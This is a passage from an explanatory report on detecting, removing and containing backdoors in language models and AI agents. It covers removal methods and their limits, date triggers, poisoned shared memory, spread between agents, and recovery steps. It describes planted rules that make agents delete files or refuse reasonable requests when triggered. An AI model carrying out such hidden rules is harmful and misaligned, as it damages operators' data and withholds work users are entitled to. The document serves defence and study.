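A second backdoor should be easier to train into a model that already has one, so the model's loss should start lower than a clean model's loss, $L_{\text{clean}}$. If the difference is below the threshold *τ*, BackFlush leaves the suspect model unchanged. A defender without a clean model can't compute $L_{\text{clean}}$, and would have to skip this check and treat every suspect as backdoored.

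BackFlush also preserves watermarks, which are secret triggers that owners plant to prove a model is theirs. Rachapudi and colleagues say watermarks and backdoors work by the same mechanism. An attacker might therefore be able to plant a backdoor the way an owner plants a watermark, and BackFlush might preserve it too.

### Learning from deliberately poisoned copies

*Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* (Antipov, 2026), an article for the Russian security site SecurityLab, describes three new methods for removing hidden rules. One edits adapters. Another makes a model store any hidden rule in a separate block during training, so that the developer can switch the block off before release. The third is for unknown triggers and comes from *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* (Li and Kim, March 2026).

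Li and Kim first looked at where training stores a backdoor. Each block of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between words, and an *MLP* part, which processes the information at each word. Undoing the changes made by poisoning in every attention part left the backdoor working, while undoing them in every MLP part removed it. Undoing them in only some of the MLP parts worked only if it covered at least 12 consecutive blocks. A rule learned from poisoned data can therefore have many redundant copies, unlike a Lazarus edit, which changes only a few neurons.

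Their removal method makes six pairs of copies of the suspect model. In each pair, both copies train on the same clean data, but one also learns an artificial backdoor. Subtracting the clean copy from the poisoned one leaves the effect of the artificial backdoor, because whatever was already in the suspect is in both copies and largely cancels out:

$$
\Delta_i = \theta_i^{\text{poisoned}} - \theta_i^{\text{clean}}
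$$

Each pair has a different trigger and payload. The method ranks the model's components by how much they change across the pairs and how consistent the direction of change is. It resets the highest-ranked components, then fine-tunes the model on about 200 clean examples to repair the damage. The table gives the average attack success rate (in percent) over five kinds of attack on two Llama 2 models from 2023.

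| Payload and model size | No defence | Clean fine-tuning, full model | Li and Kim's method, full model | Li and Kim's method, adapter only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the tone of answers, 7 billion weights | 28.2 | 30.0 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Changes the tone of answers, 13 billion | 52.4 | 52.2 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Refuses reasonable requests, 7 billion | 82.0 | 82.7 | 6.7 | 10.8 |
| Refuses reasonable requests, 13 billion | 84.8 | 87.8 | 26.5 | 12.9 |

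The refusal backdoors are the better test, because some of the tone backdoors barely worked even without a defence. In the larger full model, more than a quarter of triggered requests still produced a refusal after cleaning. Even 6.7% is a lot for a date trigger, because every request contains the trigger once the date arrives. At that rate, an agent that handles 1,000 requests a day would run the payload about 67 times daily.

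Li and Kim compare their method to a vaccine, which teaches the immune system what different variants of a virus have in common. Their results give this idea only weak support. In one test, the attack success rate was 10.3% when components were ranked by the size of their changes alone, 77.0% when they were ranked by consistency alone, and 10.7% when both were used. Consistency seems to have preserved slightly more of the model's general ability, but it didn't help remove the backdoor.

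### Whether the rule is gone or only suppressed

An attack success rate of zero after cleaning doesn't prove the rule is gone. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, examined methods that edit an adapter's weights directly, including the one in the SecurityLab article. Their own version removes the direction in which the adapter's output changes most when somebody adds a phrase to the prompt. The phrase needn't be the trigger, and polite endings such as "thank you" worked because an adapter has few independent directions and the strongest one carried much of the backdoor. The edit lowered the attack success rate from 60.4% to zero in less than five seconds, but removing a single direction failed on one of the three model designs.

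Fu and Gao then retrained the cleaned adapters on five poisoned examples. After one pass, adapters cleaned with most of the existing methods they tested had attack success rates of 92% to 100%. A clean model given the same training was at 0%, so the cleaned adapters must have kept something of the old rule. But the clean model reached 100% after the second pass, so an attacker who can slip five poisoned examples into a company's training data gains little from the remnant. The test also doesn't establish that ordinary fine-tuning would revive the rule, although DeferBad showed that this can happen when an attacker plans for it. With Fu and Gao's improved method, the rate was 0% after one pass and about 43% after two.

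Methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge have a similar problem. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

Incomplete removal may still be worthwhile as a precaution. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) recommends cleaning a model without first checking whether it has a backdoor. On a model that describes images, its method lowered the attack success rate from 100% to 0% in one test and 1.6% in another, and the quality of ordinary descriptions hardly changed. Cleaning every model avoids false alarms because nobody has to decide which models are suspicious. However, the cleaned file no longer matches the publisher's checksum, so the company has to keep its own record of what the file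 should contain.

### Steering the model away from the payload

A defender can also leave the weights unchanged and try to suppress the rule each time the model runs. In *activation steering*, software adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's activations to push them in a chosen direction. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried this in November 2026 on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion weights.

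One steering direction came from the questions that Anthropic had used to build its successful probe for sleeper agents. Steering in that direction worked no better than steering in random directions. No single steering intervention disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. Evidently, a direction that reveals a backdoor in one model need not control backdoors in others. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but in many cases a defender who knows the trigger could block it instead.

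Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to written answers. A model may still pick the right letter when it can no longer write a good paragraph. Anyone who edits or steers a model should therefore also read some of its longer answers before deploying it again.

### Blocking every route to large-scale harm

Containment doesn't require finding the rule. Matsuoka writes *C* for the six conditions that large-scale harm requires: the planted rule (*I*), dormancy (*D*), the trigger (*T*), permission to act (*A*), a target within reach (*W*) and a failure to limit the loss (*U*). The attack also has to reach many agents, which can happen in three ways:

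$$
\begin{aligned}
Q_{\text{release}} &= C \wedge R_I \wedge R_T \\
Q_{\text{seeding}} &= C \wedge R_S \wedge R_T \\
Q_{\text{worm}} &= C \wedge R_P
\end{aligned}
$$

In the release route, many agents receive the rule in a shared model, adapter or plugin ($R_I$), and the trigger later reaches them ($R_T$). In the seeding route, clean agents pick up the rule after release, for example from a shared memory ($R_S$), and the trigger then reaches them. In the worm route, compromised agents spread the attack to other agents ($R_P$).

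A *cut set* is a set of conditions whose removal blocks every route. It is minimal if restoring any one of those conditions reopens a route. Each of the six conditions in *C* is a minimal cut set by itself. The other two minimal cut sets are $\{R_T, R_P\}$ and $\{R_I, R_S, R_P\}$.

| What the defender reliably prevents | Release | Seeding | Worm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission for the harmful action (*A*) | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
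| Compromised releases ($R_I$) | Blocked | Open | Open |
| Delivery of the trigger to many agents ($R_T$) | Blocked | Blocked | Open |
| Delivery of the trigger and spread between agents ($R_T$, $R_P$) | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Compromised releases, poisoned memory and spread between agents ($R_I$, $R_S$, $R_P$) | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

Suppose a company has a perfect scanner and installs only clean models. In March, one of its agents reads a poisoned document and saves a rule to a memory that all the agents share. An email in June contains the trigger, and every agent that reads it starts deleting files. The scanner made $R_I$ false, but the seeding route doesn't depend on $R_I$. The company could have made *A* false by having software outside the model refuse all deletions, even without knowing that the rule existed or where it was. *C*, which is part of all three routes,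 would then have been false too.

A trigger is much harder to keep from an agent when it is a date. A company can quarantine an email, but a date such as 1 January occurs for every agent at once, without anyone sending a message. The pair $\{R_T, R_P\}$ therefore does little against date triggers unless the harness can hide the date, which is rarely practical for a working agent.

Spread between agents is also easy to underestimate. In an example with invented numbers, Matsuoka considers networked agents and more isolated ones. Before removal, each compromised networked agent compromises an average of 0.75 other networked agents and 0.40 isolated ones. Each compromised isolated agent compromises 0.55 networked agents and 0.45 isolated ones. Within either group alone the attack would die out, because each agent compromises fewer than one other. But the groups reinfect each other, and the total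 grows by about 9% per round. It grows because the product of the rates between groups exceeds the product of the two groups' shortfalls from one:

$$
0.40 \times 0.55 = 0.22 \;>\; (1-0.75)(1-0.45) \approx 0.14
$$

A company that checked each group separately would wrongly conclude that both were safe.

### Limits suited to delayed attacks

Narrow permissions are the most direct way to make *A* false. An agent that files invoices has to read one inbox and write to one folder, but it doesn't need to delete mail. To prevent theft, a company can also block agents that have access to secrets from contacting the outside world, since an agent that can't send anything out can't leak a password by itself. Something outside the model has to enforce these limits. Matsuoka points out that a list of permissions the model itself interprets guarantees nothing, and that the OpenClaw harness leaves its sandbox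 off by default.

Restricting each agent to the access it needs requires somebody to work out what that is, and unusual tasks fail until somebody grants an exception. Delayed attacks make these exceptions risky, because people are most willing to grant exceptions after an agent has behaved well for months. Exceptions that expire after a day or a week limit this risk.

For actions the agent does need, separate software can check each request against fixed rules. It might allow payments only to suppliers on an approved list that the agent can't edit. If a hidden rule made the model request a payment to anyone else, the software would block it. These rules take work to maintain and sometimes block legitimate payments. They also can't catch every harmful action. For example, a rule that checks only where the agent saves a file would allow a program with a subtle security flaw.

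A company can hold irreversible actions until staff are present to approve them, so that a slow response at the weekend does less harm. If the agent in the earlier weekend example had to wait for approval of its 60 deletions an hour, no files would be missing by 10:00 on Monday, and the 3,360 queued requests would be hard to overlook.

The cost of holding actions is delay. If staff work from 8:00 to 18:00 on weekdays and requests arrive evenly through the week, the average wait before anyone is available is

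$$
\frac{4 \times \frac{14^2}{2} + \frac{62^2}{2}}{168} \approx 14 \text{ hours}
$$

The gap in review lasts 14 hours on a weeknight and 62 hours over the weekend. Even an agent that makes two requests for approval an hour leaves 124 for Monday morning, and a tired reviewer may approve them all. Making fewer actions irreversible helps. If "delete" moves a file to a folder that the agent can't empty for 14 days, the agent can carry on and staff can still undo the damage. A message to an outsider can't be undone this way, so messages to new addresses still have to wait for approval.

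Staggered updates keep a bad version from reaching every copy of an agent at once. A company with 1,000 agents might update 250 a week. If the payload runs when the new version first starts, as the attacker intended with Amazon Q, it reaches at most 250 agents in the first week. However, the last group waits three weeks for security fixes, and staff have to support two versions in the meantime.

Staggering the update helps much less against a trigger set to a fixed date. If the company finishes the update in October and the trigger is 1 January, all 1,000 copies still activate together. Keeping some agents on an older version or a different model for several months would protect better but cost more. The company could also run one copy in a sandbox with its date set a week ahead and give it duplicates of current requests. This could reveal a date trigger a week before it affected the other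 copies, but only if all the dates the sandboxed copy sees agree.

Backups limit the loss only if the agent can't alter them. The agent's credentials shouldn't give access to the backup system, and the storage should block changes for a fixed period, even by an administrator. Storing a full copy of 10 terabytes of files plus a year of daily changes takes about 46.5 terabytes if 1% of the data changes each day. Unchangeable storage also makes it harder to erase a customer's data on request.

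### Recovery after activation

After stopping the agent, the company has to check every place where the rule might remain. Matsuoka gives a different remedy for each place.

| Where part of the attack may remain | What to do |
|---|---|
| Weights and adapters | Replace them with a known good version, and withdraw models built from the bad one |
| Chat templates and loading software | Reinstall them as well as the weights |
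| Memory and document stores | Quarantine them, then rebuild from records whose origin is known |
| Startup instructions and settings | Restore a signed copy stored where the agent couldn't change it |
| Plugins, hooks and packages | Uninstall them, rebuild the environment and replace every credential they could reach |
| The email or document with the trigger | Clear the conversation and quarantine the item before opening it again |
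| Permissions | Revoke and reissue them, then check that the files they covered are intact |

Some malware wipes a machine when it loses its stolen credentials, so the company should disable the malware before revoking them. It should then revoke every stolen credential, as Grafana Labs learned after missing one. If several agents share a memory, the company should also isolate them all before rebuilding any, or a rebuilt agent may pick up the rule again from one that is still compromised.

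Restoring a backup after a delayed attack can also restore the hidden rule. Suppose that on 3 March an attacker plants a false memory in an agent, with an instruction to delete files whenever the date is 12 June or later. The deletions start on 12 June, and the company restores everything from its 11 June backup, which contains all the files but also the false memory. The date condition is still met, so the agent starts deleting files again as soon as it restarts.

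The company should restore its files from the 11 June backup, made just before the damage, but the agent's memory and settings from a backup made before 3 March, when the attacker planted the rule. It then has to give up more than three months of legitimate memories or check them one by one. If the company keeps backups for only 30 days, every backup of the memory contains the rule. If it doesn't know when the attacker planted the rule, it can't identify a safe backup by date and has to rebuild the memory from trusted records.

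After an attack activates, the defender may be able to find the trigger in the logs. Before reconnecting the restored system, the defender can run it in a sandbox with the same date, email or phrase and see whether the payload returns. If the rule is in the weights and there is no clean version, knowing the trigger also helps the defender remove the rule more precisely. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) uses information about the trigger to find the backdoor's direction in the model's activity and edit it out of the weights. Removing the whole direction also weakened the model's refusals of harmful requests, because the backdoor's direction overlaps with the one for refusals, so the method leaves the overlapping part in place. The method completely removed a backdoor that inserted malicious code.

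A successful test with the known trigger does not show whether the system has a second rule with a different trigger. The restored system should therefore go back into service with narrower permissions than it had before the attack.
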